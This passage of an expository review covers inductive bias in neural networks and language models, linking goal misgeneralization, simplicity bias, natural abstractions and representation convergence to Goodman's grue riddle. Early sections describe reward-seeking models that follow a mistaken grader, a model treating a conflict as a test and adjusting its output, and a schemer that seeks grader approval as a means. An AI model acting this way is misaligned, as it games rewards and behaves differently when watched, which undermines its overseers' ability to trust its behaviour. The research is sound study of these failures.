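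Traits can also spread without being rewarded themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to its covariance with reproductive success, and puts reward in the place of reproductive success. The researchers simulated a small policy and gave some of its actions a trait that the reward function ignored. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in high-reward actions and rarer when it tended to occur in low-reward ones. Running to the right in CoinRun is such a trait, with the strongest possible link to reward.

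The prediction about variety is consistent with CoinRun, even though variety helped there, because CoinRun had two kinds of variety. New layouts and monsters didn't stop agents from learning to go right, since going right earned full reward in all of them. Moving the coin did help, because agents that just went right then lost reward.

It is hard to find a training case that penalizes reward-seeking the way moving the coin penalizes an agent with the wrong goal. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full reward in every graded task. When the grader is mistaken, that model earns more reward than one that does what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues conclude that widening the range of training tasks may not remove reward-seeking. Minimax regret would not remove it either, since a perfect reward-seeker has no regret in any level with a reward. Reward-seeking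 and the intended goal can lead to different behavior where the grader is wrong or absent.

### Proxies that a test does not separate

An experiment can reveal a proxy only if its test cases separate that proxy from the intended goal. If Ramanauskas and Şimşek had tested only the red line against the yellow gem, they would have had no reason to doubt that the agents had learned to pursue yellow. Langosco and colleagues could not tell "go right" from "reach the wall" until they built a wall that agents could walk through. In both cases, someone had to think of the alternative goal before anyone could test for it. Some of the maze agents also reached invisible objects in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random moves, and nobody has identified how.

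The same limit applies to Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization. It compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal on a list with how probable it would be if the agent were following fixed rules without a goal. The agent has misgeneralized if the first probability is higher and the reward is low. In a small grid where every square was a possible goal, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed. But the list contained only goals of the form "get to this square", so the method could not have identified a goal of reaching one square in the first N episodes and another square later.

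A test that could distinguish two goals can also fail because the model recognizes it as a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred. Their invented documents make models less likely to recognize a test. They found no independent way to learn a real model's goal, so they checked the method on models trained to have a known one.

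Their definition also deliberately does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that, like the schemer in Carlsmith's report, wants it only as a means to some other goal. Both would follow the grader in every test described here. To tell them apart, testers would need a situation in which the grader no longer had any power over the model and the model believed this.

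## Experiments on networks and language models whose examples fit more than one rule

When an agent fails in a maze, it takes careful work to tell whether it lacks skill or has the wrong goal. Classifiers, networks that only assign a label to an input, are easier to study because a researcher can build each input from parts and so know exactly which rules fit the training examples.

### Networks that used only the simplest feature

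The best-known early experiments of this kind are in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). (Harshay Shah, the first author, is not the Shah of *Goal Misgeneralization*.) They used pictures with a handwritten digit above a small colour photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. The digit alone identifies the class, and the photograph alone nearly does, since a network that saw only the photographs labelled 95.4% of them correctly.

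To find out which half of each picture a trained network relied on, the researchers replaced each picture's digit with one from a randomly chosen picture and left the photograph alone, then did the reverse. With random digits, four standard image networks could no longer tell the classes apart. With random photographs, they did as well as before, and their confidence in each answer hardly changed.

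With artificial data, researchers could define simplicity precisely. A feature is simpler if a classifier needs fewer straight pieces to use it. Each example consisted of 50 numbers. For one of them, a single cut separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four cuts. The networks relied entirely on the one-cut number, even when the researchers raised the number of banded ones to 249. Similar networks could learn the bands, and they classified every case correctly once the researchers removed the one-cut number.

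The networks also relied on the one-cut number in another dataset, where it gave the right answer only 95% of the time and each banded number was perfectly reliable. They got about 95% of new cases right but had fitted at least 98% of their training cases, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of using the banded numbers.

Shah and colleagues also rotated the numbers at random before training, so no input carried only the simple feature. The networks relied on the same feature across several architectures, optimizers and rotated encodings. Training loss alone can't provide that much stability. But a nonlinear change of encoding would undo it, as with green and grue. If engineers recoded a banded number so that all the bands of one class came first, a single cut would separate the classes.

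Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that the earlier theory covers only very specialized datasets. They prove a similar result for a much wider range of datasets, in which the features are independent within each class and exactly one feature separates the classes with a single threshold. When they trained networks on photographs, such as pictures of land birds and water birds, the networks depended on only a few directions in the input, although the remaining directions held enough information for a second network to do well.

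But their results are for networks with one hidden layer, and they cite evidence that large models pretrained on varied data do learn rich features. Networks may therefore rely on only one feature mainly when they learn a single task from scratch.

### When more data makes a network change its rule

How much data a network has also affects whether it moves on from a simple feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. Suppose you want to send a friend the labels of N pictures that she can already see. You could describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send whatever corrections it needs. The total cost in bits is

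L(p) + the sum, over the N pictures, of −log₂ p(true label)

Here p is the rule, L(p) is the length of its description, and p(true label) is the probability that it gives to the correct label. A picture costs nothing if the rule is certain of the correct label, and one bit if the rule gives it a probability of 1/2. Some labels may be partly random, which costs every rule the same, so on average the best rule is the one with the lowest value of

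L(p) + N × excess data cost

The excess data cost is the average number of extra bits per picture compared with the best possible predictions. The total number of bits includes L(p) once and the excess for every picture, so short rules give the smallest total for small datasets and accurate rules give the smallest total for large ones.

#### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, a version of a dataset known as Colored MNIST. The task was to say whether the digit was below 5. Each picture came from one of two environments and could contain three clues:

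- The shape of the digit.
- Its colour. In one environment the low digits were green and the high ones red, and in the other environment the colours were reversed.
- A watermark, which was a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right-hand edge. Each environment had its own set of patterns.

In one experiment there were no watermarks, and three quarters of the pictures came from the first environment. Colour therefore gave the right label 75% of the time and shape gave it every time. Predicting from colour costs 0.81 bits per picture. If we suppose that the colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and the shape rule 4,150 bits (both numbers are invented), the totals are:

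| Number of pictures | Cost of the colour rule | Cost of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 910 bits | 4,150 bits |
| 5,000 | 4,150 bits | 4,150 bits |
| 20,000 | 16,300 bits | 4,150 bits |

An ideal compressor would use colour up to 5,000 pictures and shape after that.

In the other main experiment, the pictures came equally from both environments, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy, and set the colours according to the labels after flipping. A network could get every label right by using the watermark to identify the environment and then looking at the colour, but this required memorising 100 patterns. With moderate amounts of data the networks relied on shape, but with more data they switched to the watermark rule, which would fail in any environment with new watermarks.

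Nobody can calculate the length of a rule's shortest description, so Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) by how quickly a network learns the rule. They trained fresh networks on larger and larger samples in which only one feature carried information about the label, and added up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the networks had finished learning. They used these estimates to predict the dataset size at which each switch between features would happen.

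The predicted and observed sizes were close across many versions of the task, with a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns. They shifted gradually from one feature to another and used both for a while, whereas an ideal compressor would switch abruptly.

The agreement is impressive, but L(p) comes from timing the same kind of network on each feature separately, which makes agreement more likely. Because each estimate requires training many networks from scratch, the researchers used only small fully connected networks and easy images. They also treated the features as separate alternatives, although features in real data overlap and combine.

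The watermark rule has the same form as grue. A picture gets the label "low" if its digit is green and its watermark is from the first set, or if its digit is red and its watermark is from the second set. Grue uses the date of examination instead of a watermark. Networks can therefore learn a gruesome rule, and will when it predicts the training labels better than an ordinary one. These networks were trained on both environments, like a gemologist who had examined emeralds both before and after t.

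### Grue under the cost formula

The green rule and the grue rule fit the examples observed before t equally well, and neither needs extra bits to encode them. The difference between their total description lengths is therefore L(grue) − L(green) however many examples there are, just as the odds between such rules stay fixed under Solomonoff's prior.

L(p) depends on the learner, as program length depends on the machine. Marty and colleagues note that a learning algorithm can have prior knowledge built into its primitives, the basic operations from which it composes rules, and that this changes description length.

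Estimating L(p) from the speed of learning can't decide between the two rules either if all the examples come from before t, because both rules give those examples the same labels and networks learn them at the same speed. To find a difference, someone would have to train networks on gems from both periods, once with green labels and once with grue ones. But anyone who has gems from both periods and knows the right labels can already tell which rule is correct.

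The formula shows why a few separating cases can be so effective. Suppose 1% of the training examples come from after t, and the wrong rule needs about 7 extra bits to encode the label of each one because it gives the correct label a low probability. That averages 0.07 extra bits per training example. Even if the wrong rule's description is 700 bits shorter, it loses that advantage after 10,000 examples. Something similar may explain why moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels was enough, although the formula applies to predicting labels, not earning rewards.

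Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining lowers L(p) for some rules, because a network can easily reuse features it has already learned. This could be a non-arbitrary reason for a network to favour green. If it had earlier learned from things of many kinds and periods, colour would be easy to reuse because it had been useful there, and the engineers would not have had to choose it. The argument works only if the earlier data included cases in which colour and its grue-like rivals differ.

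### Freezing one input bit

The closest experimental version of grue is one in which part of the input never changes during training. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained networks on lists of bits, each +1 or −1. They held one bit at +1 during training, or left out certain combinations of bits, and then tested the networks on every possible list.

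If the frozen bit is t, the green rule "output c" and the grue rule "output c × t" agree on every training case. Abbe and colleagues found that networks tend to learn the rule of lowest *degree*. A rule's degree is the largest number of bits it multiplies together. The green rule has degree 1 and the grue rule has degree 2, so the networks tend to learn the green rule.

The lowest-degree rule need not be the intended one. Suppose three people vote, with +1 for yes and −1 for no, and a network must learn whether the majority said yes. The majority is

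(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

If the first two voters never both vote no in training, another formula agrees with this one on every training case and has no product of three votes:

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

When the first two voters both vote no and the third votes yes, this formula gives +1, so a network that had learned it would output a win for yes, even though yes lost by two votes to one.

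#### Why low degree is cheap

Abbe and colleagues prove the tendency for *random features models*, networks with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the second set of weights and leaves the first at its random starting values. With d input bits, the square of a random unit's response to any particular product of k bits is roughly 1/dᵏ, so the second set of weights must have a total squared size of at least about dᵏ to express that product. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it replaces a product of two bits with a single bit whenever the two agree on the training cases.

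With 100 input bits, a product of two bits needs roughly 100 times the squared size that a single bit needs. The preference for a single bit can be weak in a network with only two input bits, as in the example of the robot's kernel, and adding irrelevant inputs strengthens it.

The proof requires a very wide network, a target that depends on only a few of many input bits, and a suitable activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its weighted sum. The researchers also have proofs for some linear networks that start from very small weights. Their evidence for transformers, the architecture behind language models, is experimental. With 15 input bits, a transformer that could attend to the whole input at once learned rules that, averaged over ten runs, were very close to the lowest-degree ones in all three main tests.

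#### Exceptions

Some networks learned a mixture of the two rules. A network that learns (1 − α)c + αct, where α is the share of the higher-degree rule, outputs 1 − 2α for a green gem after training, when c = +1 and t = −1. The green rule would output +1, and the grue rule would output −1.

Abbe and colleagues measured α in transformers with *causal attention*, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, as in GPT models. There were 16 input bits, and the results depended on where the two important ones stood:

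| Transformer with causal attention | Frozen bit | Other bit | α | Output for a later green gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With position information | first | second | 0.17 | +0.66 |
| Without it | first | second | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Without it | second | first | −0.02 | +1.04 |
| Without it | sixteenth | fifteenth | 0.47 | +0.06 |
| Without it | fifteenth | sixteenth | 0.06 | +0.87 |

In the second row, the network very slightly favours grue. Moving the frozen bit by one place reverses this preference, so it has nothing to do with colour or time. In most other positions the preference for low degree was strong, and it was always present when the network had position information.

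There were several other exceptions:

- If a network has few or no irrelevant inputs, the preference can fade or disappear. A transformer trained on the product of four bits, with one of them frozen, almost recovered the full product when there were no other bits.
- Ordinary networks with four hidden layers learned mixtures of the two rules, and so did some very wide ones with two layers. High learning rates increased the share of the higher-degree rule.
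- Random features models with the common ReLU activation, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have no clear preference for a product of three bits over a product of four. They do prefer a single bit to a product of two.

A designer can also override the preference for low-degree rules. In one experiment, the target was a sum of 15 products of three neighbouring bits, with the bits arranged in a circle. The lowest-degree rule that fitted the training cases broke this circular pattern. When the researchers penalised the transformer for changing its output after the bits were reordered, its average error on unseen cases fell from 8.14 to 0.95. A person would probably find the unbroken pattern simpler because a single phrase describes it, but it has a higher degree. "Simplicity bias" can therefore mean different things in different experiments.

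Degree also depends on the encoding. If the engineers supplied the grueness bit g instead of c, the same preference would favour the grue rule.

### Where people and networks divide

When examples fit more than one rule, people prefer some rules over others. Ishita Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, use a test from psychology to compare people with networks. A learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", and must name a green circle. The name could depend on colour, which gives "dax", or on shape, which gives "fep". Earlier research found that people usually generalize names by shape, so they are expected to answer "fep".

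Now suppose the feps include a purple diamond as well as a purple circle, and the green diamond is still the only dax. Diamonds have been given both names, so shape can't determine the name. People typically conclude that colour does and call the green circle a dax. A learner that judges by overall similarity remains undecided, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps.

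Standard neural networks behaved more like the similarity-based learner, and also found some features easier to learn than others. The paper takes the human pattern from earlier psychology research and did not test people. Its result seems to conflict with that of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored all features but one, probably because the features in those earlier datasets differed greatly in simplicity. When two features are closer in simplicity, networks often mix them, as they did near the switches in Marty and colleagues' experiments.

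### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Its inductive bias then comes from its earlier training. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on this bias in two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. The basic version had been trained mainly to predict text, and the other had been trained to follow instructions.

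Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. For instance, every example with label 1 was a positive film review and every example with label 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either the reviewer's opinion or the topic. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 cases where the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

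Both models were much more likely to label a text by the opinion it expressed than by its topic, length, final punctuation or use of a word such as "food". The models differed on tasks with pairs of texts. When the label could depend either on whether one sentence followed from another or on a superficial feature such as shared words, the basic model tended to use the superficial feature, while the instruction-trained one used the meaning. On comments that were toxic or harmless, neither model clearly favored toxicity over features such as the religion a comment mentioned, or the reverse.

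The preference for opinion resembles Goodman's entrenchment. People often sort reviews by whether they are favourable and hardly ever by whether they end in an exclamation mark, and the models learned from text that people wrote. Si and colleagues suggest that training on instructions may also have included tasks similar to the ones they tested, which would give the models a more direct record of using such rules. Neither explanation is established, and the researchers did not ask people which rule they would infer from the same 16 examples.

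The researchers also tried to steer the models towards the less usual feature. The table gives the average share of test cases in which the models followed it:

| Change to the prompt | Basic GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that hint at the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
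| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Some examples that fit only the intended rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Naming the feature influenced the instruction-trained model slightly more than giving it evidence for that feature. In the cost formula, by contrast, separating examples are what counts for a learner that starts from scratch. Neither method changed some preferences. The instruction-trained model still went by opinion when the researchers told it to use punctuation, and when they gave it examples that fitted only the punctuation rule.

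### Do language models choose the simplest hypothesis?

Newer models can state the rules they infer. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether those rules are the simplest that explain the evidence, using small invented worlds. In an easy problem, the model learns that Amy, Pamela and Jerry are "dalpists" and that all three are "rainy". The best hypothesis is that all dalpists are rainy. Harder problems have a tree of nested categories and several missing facts.

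An answer is *weakly* correct if it explains every observation and *strongly* correct if it also matches the simplest explanation. A third score takes the average number of observations each hypothesis in the answer helps to explain and divides it by the same average for the simplest explanation. In one example, the simplest explanation has three hypotheses that each help to explain three observations, so its average is 3. An answer that uses five hypotheses a total of ten times has an average of 2, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67.

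On the easiest problems, with one missing fact and a one-level tree, all seven models tested got more than 80% right by either standard. When several facts were missing, adding a second level reduced accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for all but one model. GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI models trained to reason at length, did better than an older open model. On shallow trees their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect, but their strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the trees grew. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 now exist and may have narrowed this gap.

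Some of the less simple answers are only redundant, such as "every gomper is rainy, and every dropant is rainy" when all dropants are gompers. Others make different predictions. A model that should have inferred that all rodents are mammals might say only that all rats and all squirrels are, which leaves beavers undecided. Models also repeated an observation as its own explanation, reversed a rule ("all mammals are cats") or mentioned things that were not in the problem. They usually failed by generalizing too little or in the wrong direction, and none of these answers contains a grue-like switch.

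Sun and Saparov conclude that the models fall short of human parsimony, but they did not have people solve the problems. They asked three people with graduate training in science or engineering to choose the best of three given explanations for each of 100 problems. The simplicity score agreed with the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule of thumb based on length and 33% for random choice, so these people were not just choosing by the number of words. Their choices don't show which concepts people find simple, because each problem came with its categories already defined.

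No published study appears to have given a language model examples that fit both "green" and "grue" and then asked about a case from after t. Si and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt. Sixteen reviews dated before 2030 and labelled favourable or unfavourable would fit both the ordinary rule and a rule that swaps the labels from 2030 onwards, but the two rules would give different labels to a review dated 2031. If a model chose the ordinary rule, the reason would still be unclear, since its training text probably included discussions of Goodman's riddle as well as many ordinary uses of "green".

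A more informative test would describe every emerald to the model as "grue" or "bleen". The hypothesis that all emeralds are green would then need the longer form Aaronson gives, "grue before January 1, 2030, and then bleen afterwards". If the model still predicted green emeralds, it could not be because that hypothesis was shorter in the prompt's vocabulary.

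## Whether different networks arrive at the same concepts

A language model that predicted green emeralds even though its prompt called every stone "grue" or "bleen" would probably be relying on an internal concept of colour. One model might have such a concept by accident, but accident would be a poor explanation if many networks with different seeds, architectures and training data all learned it separately. We would then have more reason to think the concept is not arbitrary than if only one model had learned it.

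Networks can agree on the wrong concept, though. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents learned to go right rather than to get the coin, whatever their random seed. Learners that are not really independent may also agree for uninteresting reasons, like ten people who read a story in the same newspaper.

### Natural abstractions

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth expects a great deal of agreement. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, he divides his *natural abstraction hypothesis* into three claims:

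- Many kinds of agent, whether evolution or training shaped them, will converge on roughly the same abstractions, because of how the physical world is built.
- These are mostly the abstractions that people use.
- They come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance.

A water bottle illustrates the last claim. It contains an enormous number of particles, but somebody across the room needs only about six numbers for its position and orientation, and a few more for the lid, because noise wipes out the rest. Wentworth has proved a version of this, the telephone theorem, for worlds in which things directly affect only what is near them. In such worlds, only information that is almost perfectly preserved along the way still matters far away.

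Wentworth's main evidence is how quickly children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits, and each could count as an apple or not. A learner that took every way of sorting them seriously would need about as many labelled examples as there are images, but a baby needs one or two. So babies must already favour some ways of sorting things, as Quine also argued. This is good evidence that humans have a strong prior, but weaker evidence that other learners share it, because babies may share it through their common ancestry and similar eyes.

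Good performance alone would not produce shared concepts. As Wentworth points out, a system could scramble every input, do all its work on the scrambled version, unscramble its answer and still behave perfectly. He expects shared concepts to arise because training also favours strategies that keep working when the data or the weights change slightly.

### When two learners must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's. An example with emeralds shows how it works. Suppose each mine in some region yields stones of a single colour, green or blue, and somebody fills one sack from every mine before t and another after t. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything the sacks might contain, but they may use different hidden variables, or *latents*, to work them out. Alice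 uses the mine's colour, which meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once she knows the colour, the early sack gives her no further information about the late one.
- *Redundancy*: either sack by itself reveals the colour.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. If Bob's variables also satisfy mediation, they account for everything the sacks have in common. Both sacks carry information about the colour, so the colour must be a function of Bob's variables. Bob may keep track of much else, but anyone who knew his variables could work out Alice's.

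Alice can be sure of this only if her variable is redundant, meaning that each sack reveals it on its own. Bob could use either the whole early sack or the whole late sack as his variable, since both trivially satisfy mediation, and Alice's concept must be recoverable from whichever he chooses.

This holds up better against Goodman's speaker than convexity or program length did. Describing the late sacks by grueness instead of colour swaps two labels and loses no information, so both conditions hold exactly as before. The grue speaker sorts the mines into the same two groups, although she says the green mines give grue stones early and bleen ones late.

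However, the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about both sacks. In a world where the mines that give green stones before t give blue ones afterwards, a mine's grueness would be the natural latent. Someone who has seen only early sacks cannot tell whether she is in that world. The theorem therefore leaves Goodman's riddle open, because it determines which concept fits a set of predictions but not which predictions to make.

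Natural latents also do not always exist. If only 60% of a mine's stones had its main colour, a single stone would be weak evidence of what that colour was, though a sack of a thousand would nearly always be enough to identify it. Most interesting cases are similarly approximate. For example, temperature is approximately a natural latent of a gas in equilibrium, because any sizeable portion of the gas gives a precise estimate of it, and distant portions are almost unrelated apart from sharing it.

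The theorem allows for such approximation. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results usually agree, so someone who has seen one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's result. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits.

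A neural network need not contain tidy variables like Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that connects the things it explains. They have not proved this, but researchers can test it on real networks.

### Comparing networks by their neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, different data and different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

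Two networks represent the same input with different lists of numbers, often of different lengths, so we cannot compare the lists directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network represents similarly. They took captioned pictures from Wikipedia and, for each one, found the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly to it and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to its caption. The score is the average share of the ten pictures whose captions are among the ten captions. If four of the ten pictures found for a lighthouse picture have captions on the other list, the lighthouse picture contributes 0.4.

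Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models also agreed more with vision networks, though they had been trained only on text. The score between the two kinds of network reached only 0.16, which means that more than eight in ten neighbours differed. This is still far above chance, since unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with 1,024 pictures. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

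One of their tests concerns colour, as Goodman's example does. Language models trained only on text arranged colours much as people perceive them, and so did a calculation based on which colours occur together in photographs. People produced both the text and the photographs, but the text contained only words for colours.

They also prove convergence for an idealized learner that represents two observations as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict. A one-to-one change of encoding doesn't alter these frequencies, so the learner would reach the same similarities whether its engineers supplied colour and time or grueness and time. Real encodings are rarely one-to-one. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their experiments, more detailed captions produced more agreement.

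#### What survives recalculation

Several studies from 2026 dispute how much of this agreement is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways large networks can look alike by chance. Some similarity scores rise when networks represent each input as a long list of numbers and the test contains few inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so for networks with 30 and 20 layers, the reported score is the highest of 600.

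Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each goes with the wrong picture, and see how high the score gets by luck. Only the excess over that level counts. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, and calculated how closely each measure followed the language model's ability:

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
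| Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairs of inputs at once | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of points to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly distinguishes agreement on relations from agreement on distances.

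Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself produce the effect seen after applying it. The best match expected by chance over many layers rises as networks grow, and subtracting it can turn a real upward trend into a downward one. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When the researchers compared networks at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction after correction. So it is still unclear whether networks agree on the overall arrangement of things as well as on neighbours.

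The evidence from neighbours is also limited, because *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap collapses on larger test sets if the number of neighbours stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to scale. The ten nearest pictures out of 1,000 are the nearest 1%, while the ten nearest out of 100,000 are the nearest 0.01%, which is a much finer comparison. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the test set, the overlap stays nearly constant. Networks therefore seem to agree more on broad groupings than on fine distinctions.

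Neighbour lists are a good test for gruesome concepts because the grue speaker disagrees with us about which things are alike. If a network represented grueness instead of colour, the neighbours of an early green gem would include late blue ones. But comparing two networks' lists would reveal this only if the test set included late gems, and a set of ordinary pictures contains nothing equivalent to them.

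#### Whether the networks are independent

Networks with a shared architecture agree to some extent before they learn anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found a similarity (CKA) score of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random weights. On that measure, training made the models less alike. A high score between two language models may therefore reflect their shared architecture rather than anything they learned about the world. This concern matters less for comparisons of vision networks with language models, which have less in common.

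Networks may also agree because researchers make similar choices. Huh and colleagues note that developers often aim for systems that reason as people do and favour designs that suit the available hardware, and that either preference could produce agreement that other kinds of intelligence would not share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to, which seems a fair description of the field at the end of 2026.

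### Features that change with the seed

Two networks that treat the same inputs as alike may still build their representations from different features. This is consistent with Roeder and colleagues' theorem, which determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map. Researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite the activity at one place in a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. They then name a direction after looking at the inputs that activate it, using labels such as "percentage signs" or "adverbs of frequency".

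If a network had one true set of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it with different random seeds should both find that set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by pairing the features from two runs as well as possible and counting a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of its directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30% were shared. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and about 35% of the features from one run appeared in none of eight others. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a person who read one dictionary would find sensible concepts in it without knowing that another run would have given different ones.

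The size of the dictionary also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain why with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at once, so it favours the combinations. In GPT-2, they split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries also contained features that smaller ones had missed entirely. On this evidence, whether blue counts as a basic feature of a network depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose.

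#### Is the network unstable, or the method?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute mismatches between dictionaries to the method. They prove that two dictionaries must match, apart from the order and scale of their features, if the activity is a sum of a few features, each autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly and the data cover enough combinations. The last condition is hard to meet. For 16 features with three active at a time, the theorem requires 940,800 suitable examples, and the number becomes astronomical for a dictionary of thousands.

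In practice, much less data was enough. On artificial data with 16 known features, TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of features active, recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard autoencoders. On a language model, the features from separate TopK runs had an average similarity of 0.80. But Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than the standard type, so the best method seems to depend on the setting.

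Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. A feature from one run had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them affected the model's predictions much less.

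The unstable features also lay within roughly the same region of the space of possible activity in every run, but each run divided that region differently. Similarly, surveyors can map the same ground using grids laid at different angles.

| Study | Network | Result for two runs with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 30% of features shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 42% of features shared |
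| Song and colleagues | A language model | Average similarity of paired features 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Average chance of reappearing about 75% |

These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only half the pairs would pass Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

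Every study in the table kept the network fixed and changed the autoencoder, so disagreement between runs is between measurements of one network and does not show that separately trained networks have different concepts. Some evidence suggests that they share individual units. Huh and colleagues cite the discovery of "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision networks. An explanation of a network's goal that rests on one autoencoder feature still needs a check with other seeds and dictionary sizes. Being able to name the feature is not enough, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also yield features with plausible descriptions.

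### Features that people cannot see

Networks might also agree with one another but not with us. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raises this possibility in discussing *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to fool a network. In the best-known case, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Pictures that fooled one network often fooled others with different architectures and training data, and even produced the same wrong labels. This was evidence against researchers' first assumption, that the network had picked up random quirks of its training pictures. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts an explanation that Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019. They trained networks only on altered pictures, such as a dog that had been changed until a network took it for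 a cat, with "cat" as its label. The new networks then did well at recognizing cats in ordinary photographs. When the researchers instead trained networks on pictures without the features that people cannot see, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate. The invisible features must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture.

Buckner calls the resulting puzzle a deeper riddle of induction. A network does not start with the inherited sense of similarity that Quine appealed to, and it projects some predicates that work on new cases even though no person could apply them by eye.

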